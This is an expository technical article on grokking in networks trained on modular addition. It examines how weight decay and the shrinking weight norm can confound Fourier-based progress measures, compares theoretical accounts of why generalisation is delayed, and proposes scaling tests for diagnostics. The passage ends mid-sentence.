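# Weight decay and weight norm as confounds in diagnostics of grokking

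## Grokking, weight decay and the measures that track Fourier structure

Grokking occurs when a neural network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. A small network learns its training examples but keeps failing on unseen ones, then begins to answer those correctly thousands of steps later, with no change in settings. The ordinary training curves are nearly flat in between, so researchers look for a diagnostic, or progress measure, which is a number computed during training that should show hidden progress towards generalisation.

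Many of the best-studied diagnostics come from networks that learn modular addition. The weights of these networks become organised around a few frequencies, and the diagnostics track that process. Most of these networks are trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The weights get smaller during the same period of training in which the frequencies get cleaner, so a diagnostic that changes during that period could be tracking either one.

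### The task and the delay

Addition modulo a prime $p$ means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by $p$. With $p = 113$, the sum of 100 and 30 is 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. Both inputs run from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs. The experimenter trains the network on a random share of these pairs and tests it on the rest. The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which doesn't encode that 5 comes after 4.

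For each pair, the network gives every candidate answer $c$ a score, called a logit, and answers with the highest-scoring candidate. Accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which turns the logits into probabilities and averages minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct answer. Accuracy and loss don't always change together. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) point out in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* that a pair counts as correct once its right logit is ahead by any amount, so a network that has fitted every pair can have a loss anywhere between zero and $\log p$, the loss of a uniform guess (4.73 for $p = 113$). In 20 runs at $p = 31$, with an optimiser that takes gradient steps of fixed length, they saw accuracy on unseen pairs climb from zero to above 90% while the training loss varied by less than 8%.

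Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the delay in *Grokking*. In their showcase run, a two-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, learned division modulo 97 from half the table. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-back half took close to a million steps to get there. The team used no weight decay in that run, to bring out how late generalisation can begin, so grokking does not always require weight decay. They did use it in most of their other experiments, and it more than halved the data the network needed to learn to compose permutations of five objects, compared with most other interventions.

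Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) introduced the Fourier diagnostics in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 128-dimensional embeddings, four attention heads and 512 hidden neurons on 30% of the table for $p = 113$, about 3,800 pairs. Each step used the whole training set, so one step is one epoch. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%. All five random seeds showed this pattern, though the timing of the rise varied.

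### What weight decay does to the weights

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of squared weights, $\|w\| = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, taken over the whole network unless a layer is named. Weight decay acts on it through the optimiser, which in Nanda and colleagues' run was AdamW, the method that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced. Write $g_t$ for the gradient of the loss at step $t$. AdamW keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and then updates the weights:

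$$m_{t+1} = \beta_1 m_t + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t$$

$$v_{t+1} = \beta_2 v_t + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t \;-\; \eta\,\frac{\hat m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t+1}}+\varepsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the weight decay, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly older values fade from the averages, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. The second term of the last line is the gradient step, and dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ makes the step roughly comparable across weights, however large or small their gradients are.

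The first term is the decay, and "decoupled" means that it stays outside that division. An older method adds a penalty on the squared norm to the loss and applies Adam to the sum. Loshchilov and Hutter showed that the two methods are equivalent for plain gradient descent, given a suitable rescaling, but differ under Adam. With the penalty, weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others, whereas AdamW's decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction.

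In Loshchilov and Hutter's algorithm, the learning rate $\eta$ does not multiply the weight decay coefficient $\lambda$, so $\lambda = 1$ would wipe out the old weights in a single step. PyTorch's implementation uses the product $\eta\lambda$ instead, as *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) notes. Nanda and colleagues used PyTorch with $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$, so decay multiplies each weight by 0.999 per step. A weight that received no gradient would halve in about 690 steps and fall to 37% of its size in 1,000. Anything in the weights that lasts for thousands of steps does so because gradient updates keep rebuilding it.

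### How a trained network adds with cosines

Nanda and colleagues took the trained network apart and found that it adds by rotation. Give each frequency $k$ the angle $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. The embedding, the matrix that turns each input number into a vector, supplies $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ for the first number and the same for the second. The attention heads and hidden neurons multiply these together, and the products combine through a school identity:

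$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

With $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, the left side is $\cos(w_k(a+b))$. A companion identity gives the sine. The output matrices then subtract the angle $w_k c$ for each candidate $c$, so the logit for $c$ contains $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. This cosine equals 1 when $c is the right answer and is smaller for every other $c$. Taking the remainder needs no separate step, because adding 113 to the sum turns the angle through exactly $k$ full circles.

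One frequency would be enough to rank the right answer first, but only just. Take $a = 100$, $b = 30$ and three of the frequencies that the network used:

| Candidate $c$ | $a+b-c$ modulo 113 | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=52$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | −0.418 | −0.410 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | −0.651 | 1.304 |

With frequency 14 alone, the logit for the wrong answer 9 is only 0.002 below the logit for the right answer. Adding the second frequency rules out 9, and adding the third lowers the logit for 1. (The example adapts one from the paper's appendix, which prints −0.56 for a cosine that comes to −0.65.) A network could also widen the 0.002 gap by multiplying its logits by a huge number, but that would require large weights, which weight decay penalizes.

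The evidence that the network relies on these waves comes from ablation, which means deleting parts and measuring the effect. In the four further seeds, removing the chosen frequencies from the logits raised the loss from about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than guessing uniformly. Removing everything else lowered it to about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. Researchers call a set of weights that carries out an identifiable computation like this one a circuit.

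### Reading the frequencies off the embedding

The embedding $W_E$ has 128 rows of 113 entries, one entry per input number. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites each row as a sum of waves. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, write out the basis: one constant list with entries $1/\sqrt{p}$, and for each frequency $k$ from 1 to $(p-1)/2$ a cosine and a sine,

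$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{p}}\,\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k j}{p}\right), \qquad \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{p}}\,\sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k j}{p}\right), \qquad j = 1,\dots,p.$$

For $p = 113$ that makes 56 frequencies. Multiplying a row entry by entry with one of these waves and adding up gives its coefficient. The strength $F_k$ of a frequency is the square root of the sum of its squared cosine and sine coefficients over all 128 rows. The waves are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, which has a consequence for everything that follows:

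$$\|W_E\|^2 = F_0^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{56} F_k^2 .$$

The Fourier spectrum shows how the embedding's squared norm is distributed across frequencies, so if the norm falls, at least one frequency must have lost power.

At the end of Nanda and colleagues' main run, six frequencies stood out in the embedding, and the later layers made substantial use of five, called the key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The other four seeds produced three or four key frequencies each, and different ones. Nanda and colleagues identified the key frequencies by applying the same transform to the neuron-logit map $W_L$, the product of the two matrices between the hidden neurons and the logits, and keeping the frequencies whose coefficients were clearly above zero.

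The Gini coefficient, familiar from statistics on income, condenses a spectrum into one number for how unequally it spreads its strength. Sort the $n$ strengths from smallest to largest, $F_{(1)} \le \dots \le F_{(n)}$. Then

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{F_{(i)}}{\sum_j F_j}\cdot\frac{n-i+\tfrac12}{n}.$$

If all 56 frequencies are equally strong, $G = 0$. If five are equally strong and the other 51 have zero strength, $G = 1 - 5/56 = 0.91$. Nanda and colleagues took the measure from Hurley and Rickard's *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008), which lists six properties that a measure of sparsity should have, including invariance to overall scale. *Sparsity Measure of a Network Graph* (2016) reports that, of the fifteen measures Hurley and Rickard compared, only the Gini coefficient had all six.

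### Four measures, three phases

Nanda and colleagues tracked four measures through training, two of which are losses computed from modified logits. For restricted loss, they took the Fourier transform of the logits over both inputs at once, kept only the constant and the 20 terms that form the waves in $a+b$ at the five key frequencies, and computed the loss from what was left. A low restricted loss means that the key frequencies are enough to perform the task. For excluded loss, they removed only the key frequencies and computed the loss on the training pairs. Removing them should barely affect a memorised solution, which should be spread across the whole spectrum, but should greatly increase the loss of a network that depends on the circuit.

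The other two measures are computed directly from the weights. One is the Gini coefficient of the Fourier strengths, computed separately for $W_E$ and $W_L$. The other is the sum of squared weights, which is the square of the weight norm.

Restricted and excluded loss both require the key frequencies, which are identified from the finished network, so these measures can only be applied to a run after it ends. A variant without this limitation computes the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and takes the largest value. The team reports that its curves look broadly similar.

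In the main run the curves bend at about the same epochs, and the team cut training into three phases there:

| Phase | Epochs | What moves | What stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall | Test loss and restricted loss stay high; Gini coefficient roughly flat |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rises; restricted loss starts to fall; sum of squared weights falls smoothly | Training loss and test loss flat; Gini coefficient creeps up |
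| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly; restricted loss keeps falling; sum of squared weights drops sharply; Gini coefficient rises sharply | Excluded loss levels off |

The phase names imply an interpretation. During circuit formation the network still fits the training pairs, but deleting the key frequencies harms its performance more and more, so it must be relying less on memorised answers and more on the Fourier circuit. The circuit is largely in place before the test loss moves. The test loss then improves suddenly as weight decay removes the remaining memorisation, which had been spoiling the answers on unseen pairs. In the four other seeds memorisation also ended by about epoch 1,400, but the two later phases began and ended at different times.

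### One rule acting on two things

Nanda and colleagues took the falling sum of squares as a sign that weight decay probably drives circuit formation. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, go further and explain grokking itself by way of the weight norm. For anyone reading a diagnostic, the difficulty starts in the update rule. The Fourier transform is linear, so AdamW's last line holds for each frequency of the embedding separately:

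$$\widehat W_k \;\leftarrow\; (1-\eta\lambda)\,\widehat W_k \;-\; \eta\,\widehat U_k ,$$

where $\widehat W_k$ stands for the coefficients of frequency $k$ and $\widehat U_k$ for those of the gradient step. The decay factor is the same for every frequency. Decay alone would lower the norm and leave the proportions of the spectrum as they were. The proportions shift because the gradient step keeps topping up the frequencies that help with the loss and neglects the others.

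Suppose an embedding has two frequencies, each of strength 1, and gradient updates exactly offset weight decay on the first but have no effect on the second. After 1,000 steps with a decay factor of 0.999, the strengths are 1 and 0.37. The norm has fallen from 1.41 to 1.07 and the Gini coefficient has risen from 0 to 0.23, but the first frequency, which is the useful one, is no stronger than it was at the start. Now suppose instead that the second frequency stays at 1 and the first grows to 2.72. The Gini coefficient again rises from 0 to 0.23, but the norm doubles to 2.90. The Gini coefficient can't distinguish these two cases, even though it is unaffected by overall scale. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan give the same warning about their own diagnostic, the share of hidden activity that depends only on $a+b$. That share can rise because this part of the activity grows or because the rest shrinks.

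Weight decay can also confound excluded loss, which rises when the part of the logits outside the key frequencies weakens. Decay can weaken that part whether or not a circuit is growing. The flat training loss over the same period is better evidence of a circuit, because something must fit the training pairs while the memorised part fades, and the ablations point to the key frequencies. Together, these results establish that a circuit takes over, but not how much of the rise in excluded loss comes from the circuit growing and how much from everything else fading.

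Some runs in the same paper suggest that sparsity depends a good deal on the regulariser. The team replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training. With half the neurons off at a time, all three seeds grokked and reached over 99.95% test accuracy, and cosines at the key frequencies still explained 86–89% of the variation in the logits. But their embeddings had Gini coefficients of only 0.20 to 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for the generalising networks trained with weight decay across various depths, primes and amounts of data. The comparison is imperfect, because dropout favours redundancy and may change the circuit itself, and the team suspects that these runs also needed more training. Still, a reader who saw only the embedding's Gini coefficient could easily have concluded that these networks had not found the Fourier solution.

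The norm does not always fall when the spectrum sharpens. He and colleagues trained a two-layer network at $p = 23$ on 75% of the table with $\lambda = 2$. While the test loss dropped steeply, each neuron's dominant frequency kept growing, the other frequencies shrank, and the parameter norm rose. They still attribute the pruning to weight decay, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) likewise treats weight decay as a threshold for the formation of Fourier structure. He and colleagues' run differs from Nanda and colleagues' in architecture, prime and share of data, so comparing the two does not show which difference reversed the direction of the norm. In Nanda and colleagues' run, the norm falls and the spectrum sharpens over the same epochs under one value of $\lambda$, so a diagnostic that responded only to the shrinking weights could produce much the same curve as one that responded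 only to the circuit.

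## What weight-norm accounts of grokking predict

The main explanations of grokking disagree about whether the fall in weight norm is how the network arrives at its circuit or only a by-product of weight decay. The answer affects how much the falling norm undermines a Fourier diagnostic. If the fall is only a by-product, a diagnostic that follows the norm may have little to do with generalisation, whereas a working diagnostic should follow the norm quite closely if losing norm is how the network arrives at its circuit.

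### A band of norms that generalise

Liu and colleagues measure how the loss depends on the weight norm. They train a network while rescaling its weights to a fixed norm after every step, record the final training and test losses, and repeat this at other norms. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is L-shaped, high at small norms and near zero at all larger ones. The test loss is U-shaped, low only in a band around some critical norm $w_c$. A network that starts above the band fits its training data quickly and then has almost no training gradient left. Weight decay alone then slowly shrinks the weights until the norm reaches the band and the test loss drops.

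Their simplest demonstration trains a student network on 100 examples labelled by a small random teacher network of the same shape. With starting weights at twice the standard scale, the student did not generalise without weight decay, generalised late with weight decay $\lambda = 0.03$, and generalised sooner with $\lambda = 1$. With starting weights at half the standard scale, it generalised quickly at all three values of $\lambda$. In a finer sweep over $\lambda$ from the larger starting weights, the time to fit the training data did not depend on $\lambda$, but the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it.

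Taken literally, this account implies that the norm is the best diagnostic. Runs with different weight decay should fall on one curve if you plot any other measure against the norm instead of the training step. In Liu and colleagues' account of modular arithmetic, however, the critical norm depends on the embedding, and is larger for a disordered embedding than for one that reflects the structure of the task. Two networks can then have the same norm and very different test accuracy, so a measure of the embedding's structure provides information that the norm doesn't.

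One of their other runs is hard to reconcile with any explanation that relies on weight decay. A network trained to predict a molecular property, initialised at three times the standard scale, showed a late, sharp drop in test loss with weight decay set to zero. They infer some implicit regularisation, meaning a pull towards simpler solutions from the training procedure itself.

### From lazy to rich training

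A network with large starting weights can also fit its data through tiny relative changes to those weights, so its internal features stay almost as random as they began and it behaves like a linear model built on top of them. This is called lazy training, and it often generalises poorly. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024) explain grokking as a late switch from lazy to rich training, in which the features change. Either weight decay or implicit regularisation can cause the switch, and Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues stress that grokking can happen without weight decay.

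Lyu and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this in terms of implicit bias, the tendency of training to reach particular solutions among the many that fit the training data. Early in training, the bias is towards the solution that fixed features would give, and later it is towards solutions that meet the conditions for having the smallest norm. The proof covers homogeneous networks, where multiplying all weights by $c$ multiplies the outputs by a fixed power of $c$, and requires the initialisation scale to go to infinity while weight decay goes to zero. Without weight decay, the switch between biases tends to come much later and be less sharp.

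On the lazy-to-rich account, a diagnostic should track how far the features have moved from where they started. The weight norm could fall, rise or stay level as they move. An experimenter can also make training lazier without changing the starting weights, by multiplying the network's outputs by a constant. A theory based only on the weight norm makes no prediction about the effect of that scaling. Lyu and colleagues' version is closer to Liu and colleagues', because it defines the late solution by its small norm.

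### A circuit that needs less norm

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) reverse the relationship in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, arguing that the norm falls because the generalising circuit takes over. They suppose that a network can fit its training data with a memorising circuit or a generalising one. A circuit is more efficient than another if it produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm. Larger logits on the right answers lower the cross-entropy loss, while a larger norm increases the weight-decay penalty, so training should gradually favour the more efficient circuit. Grokking then requires that only one of the circuits generalises, that this circuit is more efficient, and that the network learns it more slowly.

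To illustrate with a small version of their model, suppose that the generalising circuit requires a norm of 1 for each unit of logit it produces, the memorising circuit requires a norm of 2, and the total logit on the training examples must be 5.

| Logit from generalising circuit | Logit from memorising circuit | Total squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 25 |
| 4 | 1 | 20 |

The cheapest option is the last one. Moving to it from pure memorisation cuts the squared norm by 80% and leaves the training logits exactly as they were. On an unseen example the generalising circuit gives the right answer a logit of 4 and the memorising circuit gives some wrong answer a logit of 1, so the network now gets it right. (In a network with more layers, cost grows more slowly than the logit, and dropping the memorising circuit altogether can become the cheapest choice.)

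Varma and colleagues simulated a model of this kind, with lookup tables in place of real circuits. The generalising circuit began to grow noticeably by about step 2,500, then replaced the memorising one, and the total norm fell. The generalising circuit never grew when they made it the less efficient one, and there was no delay when the network learned both equally fast. They present the simulation as a check that the three conditions are enough to produce grokking, rather than as a model of any particular network.

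The account also predicts effects of training-set size. Unlike a generalising circuit, a memorising circuit gets less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store every new example. At some critical training-set size the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues predicted that this size does not depend on $\lambda$, as long as there is some weight decay, though $\lambda$ can still change how long grokking takes. They also predicted and then observed "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised loses its test accuracy after further training on a much smaller training set.

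Ungrokking could be a useful test for a diagnostic. Below the critical dataset size, memorisation needs less norm than generalisation to produce the same logits, so the norm should fall, or at least not rise, as the network loses its generalising circuit. A diagnostic that measures the circuit should drop, while one that treats a falling norm as progress should keep improving. Circuit efficiency also implies that the generalising circuit has an advantage at a fixed norm. In the example above, a squared norm of 20 gives a logit of 5 with the best mixture but only 2.2 with memorisation alone, so the mixture has lower cross-entropy even if the norm never changes.

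### How long should the norm take to fall?

If weight decay sets the pace, the length of the delay follows from the update rule. Suppose that the network has fitted its training data and the gradient step has become negligible. Only the decay factor $1 - \eta\lambda$ is then left, and each step multiplies the squared norm by its square:

$$\|w_t\|^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^{2t}\,\|w_{\text{mem}}\|^2 \approx e^{-2\eta\lambda t}\,\|w_{\text{mem}}\|^2 .$$

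Here $w_{\text{mem}}$ stands for the weights at the moment of memorisation. If generalisation arrives when the norm has fallen to $\|w_{\text{post}}\|$, the wait is

$$T \approx \frac{1}{2\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\|w_{\text{mem}}\|^2}{\|w_{\text{post}}\|^2}.$$

With $\eta = 0.001$, $\lambda = 1$ and a thirteenfold drop in squared norm, this gives about 1,280 steps. Halving $\lambda$ doubles the number of steps. Liu and colleagues write the same formula in terms of the norm rather than the squared norm, so the factors of 2 cancel.

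Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, prove upper and lower bounds of this form, up to a constant factor. Their text gives the rate for the squared norm as $\eta\lambda$ and not $2\eta\lambda$, although the squared factor does appear in the proof of their lower bound. A constant factor makes no difference to the bounds, but it does change how one reads their measurements. In ten runs on addition modulo 97, with $\eta\lambda = 0.001$, they fitted a rate of about 0.0014 per step. Set against 0.001, that looks like AdamW speeding up the decay, which is how they interpret it. Set against the correct 0.002, it is slower than pure decay, as one would expect if gradient updates were rebuilding part of what decay removed. (Their broader sweeps over $\lambda$ test whether the delay scales as the formula says.)

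The formula holds only under three conditions. First, the network must fit the training data before decay shrinks its weights too far. In Truong and colleagues' runs, plain gradient descent at $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$ failed to do this, and the weight norm collapsed towards zero. Second, the training gradient must stay negligible throughout the delay between fitting and generalization. Third, test accuracy must depend on the norm reaching a particular value.

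The assumption about the gradient fails in Nanda and colleagues' main run, which used the same $\eta$ and $\lambda$. Over the 8,000 steps of circuit formation, decay alone would have divided the squared norm by $e^{16}$, or about nine million. Weights three thousand times smaller could not have kept the training loss near zero, so the gradient must have been replacing nearly everything that decay took away. The norm therefore fell much more slowly than the formula gives for decay alone.

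Truong and colleagues assume the link between norm and test accuracy. They claim to prove that a delay requires the norm to be lower after grokking than at memorisation, but the proof assumes that the validation loss stays high while the norm is above its final level. Their 15 runs on another task, sparse parity, fit the claim, since the norm rose and there was no delay. The run by He and colleagues does not fit it easily, because the norm rose while the test loss was dropping. Power and colleagues' run without weight decay is a problem for the formula itself, which gives an infinite delay at $\lambda = 0$.

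### Losing norm without losing the fit

The weak point is the idea that all the weights shrink together. A network that has to keep fitting its training data can only lose the part of its norm that isn't needed for the fit. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates this with a two-weight model, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, trained on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit it perfectly. Starting from $(-1, 1)$, training quickly reaches $(0, 2)$, which ignores one input and doubles the other. Weight decay then moves the weights along the line of perfect fits to the one with the smallest norm, $(1, 1)$, which happens to be ordinary addition.

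The squared norm falls from 4 to 2 along the way, so the delay formula predicts a wait of $0.35/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. But $(0, 2)$ is the sum of $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, and only the $(-1, 1)$ part can shrink without spoiling the fit. After the predicted wait, the weights are at about $(0.29, 1.71)$, the squared norm is 3, and the model still can't add. The actual delay depends on how long the $(-1, 1)$ part takes to become small.

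Boursier and colleagues, whose paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025, prove the general version for very small weight decay. Training has two phases. First the weights go where they would have gone without weight decay, and settle on a set of points where the training loss is at a minimum. Then, after a time of order $1/\lambda$, they drift along that set according to

$$\frac{dw}{ds} = -P_w\,w ,$$

where $s$ is time sped up by a factor of $1/\lambda$ and $P_w$ keeps only the directions in which the loss stays flat. This is steepest descent on the norm, restricted to weights that fit the data. Musat independently proves a similar result for weights with zero training loss. In small networks that he trained on modular addition, the actual updates lined up best with this direction during grokking itself.

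Neither proof shows that the test loss must improve. Boursier and colleagues state that their result concerns optimisation, and that it is linked to generalisation because low-norm solutions often generalise better. Their results also exclude classifiers that can fit every training example under cross-entropy, because growing the weights can always lower the loss further, so it approaches zero only as the weights go to infinity. Most of the networks behind the Fourier diagnostics are of this kind. Musat's proof covers only squared loss.

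Within those limits, the theory shows how shrinkage can create structure. Boursier and colleagues generated a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3 and trained a model that multiplies two smaller matrices together on half of its entries, with $\lambda = 0.001$. The model fitted the known entries almost at once, with many large singular values (the strengths of the independent patterns that make up a matrix). Much later, as the norm fell, all but three of these decayed towards zero and the remaining three approached the true values. A sparsity measure on that spectrum would have risen as the norm fell, and the rise would have correctly reflected the model's recovery of the true rank.

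Musat makes the same point for modular addition with a simulation. He used a two-layer network with 512 hidden units at $p = 37$ and trained on 70% of the pairs. At every step he replaced the output weights with an exact fit to the training pairs, which kept the training loss at zero. He updated the embedding using an approximate equation whose only objective was to reduce the total squared norm of both layers. In five runs from different random starts, test accuracy stayed at chance for the first 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. In the one run whose features he shows, the cosine and sine parts of each frequency became equally long and perpendicular, which places the input numbers on circles.

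Norm reduction can therefore produce circular features while the training loss stays at zero. If real networks work this way, shrinkage isn't a rival explanation for a rising Fourier diagnostic, because shrinkage builds the circuit. The simulation doesn't show whether they do, because it uses squared loss and solves for one layer instead of training it. It also produces circles at each frequency, which is not the same as a spectrum concentrated on a few frequencies.

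However, much of the norm that disappears may not matter for generalisation. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) studies models that are linear in their weights and groups the directions in weight space by which predictions they affect. Its main example has 60 weights and 8 training inputs. Eight directions change the training predictions, 12 change only the predictions on unseen inputs, and 40 change no prediction at all. Weight decay shrinks the 52 directions in the last two groups at the same slow rate. From a random start, about three quarters (40/52) of the norm lost at this rate therefore has nothing to do with generalisation.

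Kim's formula for the delay replaces the ratio of total norms with the ratio of the 12-direction component's size to a threshold. Enlarging that component tenfold after the model has fitted its data leaves every training prediction unchanged, but the component then falls below the threshold about 1,100 steps later. With decoupled decay, the delay scales as $1/(\eta\lambda)$. If the decay is instead applied through the loss and the optimiser has momentum $\beta$, the delay is multiplied by $1-\beta$, which makes it a tenth as long at $\beta = 0.9$.

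His theorems don't cover AdamW, and they treat real networks only as approximately linear near a reference point. In a one-seed test on addition modulo 17, the component he had identified before grokking shrank several times more slowly than the test loss approached its final level. He infers that the features were still changing, which a linear model cannot represent.

### Three ways the norm could be involved

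These accounts, together with the worry about measurement that began the discussion, leave three possibilities for a diagnostic that changes as the norm falls.

The diagnostic may only be measuring the weight norm. In that case, it changes because weight decay lowers the norm, regardless of the circuit. None of the theories above makes this claim, because it is about the diagnostic rather than the network.

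The norm may instead be a mediator. In that case, weight decay lowers the norm, this reduction causes the circuit to form, and the diagnostic measures the circuit. Liu and colleagues' account has this structure, as does the account in which training minimises the norm on the zero-loss set.

Alternatively, weight decay may lower the weight norm and favour the generalising circuit through separate mechanisms. The circuit efficiency account is closest to this, but adds that the circuit's growth itself allows the norm to fall.

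The three make different predictions when an experimenter intervenes:

| Change | Readout | Step | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| More weight decay | Norm and diagnostic move sooner, whether or not test accuracy does | Norm, circuit, diagnostic and test accuracy all move sooner, and the diagnostic is the same at a given norm | All move sooner, but the diagnostic at a given norm can differ between runs |
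| Larger starting weights | Diagnostic starts at a different value and follows the norm | Longer wait; diagnostic moves once the norm reaches its usual level | Norm changes; the circuit's timing changes only if the larger start affects it in another way, such as lazier training |
| Norm held fixed | Diagnostic stays flat, even if test accuracy rises | Circuit forms if the held norm is low enough and fails to form if it is too high | Circuit can form and the diagnostic can rise without any fall in norm, if the separate route still operates |
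| Structure changed, norm matched | Diagnostic does not change | Diagnostic changes, and so does test accuracy | Diagnostic changes, and so does test accuracy |

Varying weight decay is the easiest of these experiments but the least informative, because the prediction in all three columns is an earlier rise. Changing the structure at matched norm exposes a readout but can't distinguish a step from a common cause. Holding the norm fixed can distinguish them if the circuit still forms at a high norm, since it then needed neither the lower norm nor the decay. If the circuit fails to form, it may have needed either one, because AdamW's decay multiplies every weight by the same number and a clamp on the whole network scales them all back up, cancelling the decay almost exactly.

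Real diagnostics can also fit partly in both columns. For example, when the Gini coefficient rises only because weight decay has removed unused frequencies, it measures both shrinkage and the cleanup that generalisation may require.

### When adjusting for the norm misleads

One shortcut is to correct for the norm statistically, by regressing both the diagnostic and test performance on the norm and checking whether the residuals still correlate. This is appropriate when the diagnostic is only a readout of the norm. Its apparent connection to generalisation then comes entirely through the norm, so the residuals should be noise.

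When the norm is a step toward generalization, the same correction can discard a good measurement. Suppose that across many checkpoints the norm has variance 1, and the circuit's strength is minus the norm plus a small independent variation of variance 0.01. The diagnostic and the test performance each equal the circuit's strength plus independent noise of variance 0.09, so their correlation is 1.01/1.10, or 0.92. After removing what the norm predicts, they share only the circuit's small independent variation, and the correlation drops to 0.01/0.10, or 0.10, even though the diagnostic measures the circuit as well as it did before.

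In a second case, the diagnostic only reads out the norm: it equals minus the norm plus noise of variance 0.09. Test performance improves as the norm falls for some unrelated reason, with independent noise of the same variance. The correlation is again 0.92 before the correction, but 0 after it. A few dozen checkpoints are too few to reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.10 from 0, so the analysis would look nearly the same whether or not the diagnostic measures the circuit.

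The correction is no safer if weight decay is a common cause. The norm then reflects how much decay the network has undergone, so removing what the norm predicts also removes much of what decay did to the circuit. Comparing runs at the same $\lambda$ and the same step avoids this, because any remaining differences can't come from different amounts of decay. Kim's example suggests that the whole-network norm may also be the wrong quantity to correct for. If most of the lost norm affects no prediction, some of the diagnostic's correlation with test performance can remain after the correction because the total norm is a poor proxy for the part that affects predictions.

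## Does the diagnostic change when only the size of the weights changes?

If a diagnostic only measures the weight norm, it should change whenever the norm changes, even if the network's circuit stays the same. Checking this requires no training, only loading a saved checkpoint, multiplying every weight by a positive number $c$, and recomputing the diagnostic.

A useful choice of $c$ is the ratio of a later norm to an earlier one in the same run. Suppose the norm falls from 60 after memorisation to 30 after generalisation. Halving all the weights of the earlier checkpoint produces a network with the later norm but the earlier structure. If that changes the diagnostic as much as training did, shrinkage alone is enough to explain the recorded change. Layers often shrink by different amounts, so the test is worth repeating with each layer multiplied by its own ratio.

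The effect on the network itself depends on the architecture. A network with $L$ layers and no bias terms is homogeneous if its neurons use ReLU, a function that passes on positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones. Multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies its logits by $c^L$ and doesn't change its answers. Nanda and colleagues' transformer is not homogeneous. Its attention scores, which determine how much each input counts, each contain four factors of the weights. Halving all the weights divides these scores by 16 and spreads the attention more evenly, which could change the network's answers. Multiplying only the last matrix by $c$ avoids this, because it multiplies the logits by $c$ and changes nothing before them.

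Normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size, can cancel a change in the size of the weights before them. The total norm is then a poor guide to the size of the outputs. For a related reason, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) restricts one of its findings to settings where a single weight norm sets the scale of the function.

### Measures of how evenly a spectrum is spread

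The Gini coefficient does not change when only the size of the weights changes. Multiplying the embedding by $c$ multiplies every Fourier strength $F_k$ by $c$, and the factor cancels because the formula divides each strength by their sum. The same holds for the neuron-logit map $W_L$, which is a product of two matrices and is therefore multiplied by $c^2$ when both are multiplied by $c$.

Two other measures of Fourier sparsity pass for the same reason. One is the share of the spectrum's energy (the sum of the $F_k^2$) that belongs to the strongest few frequencies. The other is the inverse participation ratio, which He and colleagues use. In its usual form it is

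$$\frac{\sum_k F_k^4}{\left(\sum_k F_k^2\right)^2},$$

and the factor $c^4$ appears above and below the line. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* lists the same formula under the name kurtosis and proves that it ignores scale.

Normalised spectral entropy is computed from activations instead of weights. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, a companion to their paper on the length of the delay, run 512 training examples through the network and record the $d$ activations just before the output layer. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ of the covariance matrix measure how much these activations vary along independent directions. The diagnostic is

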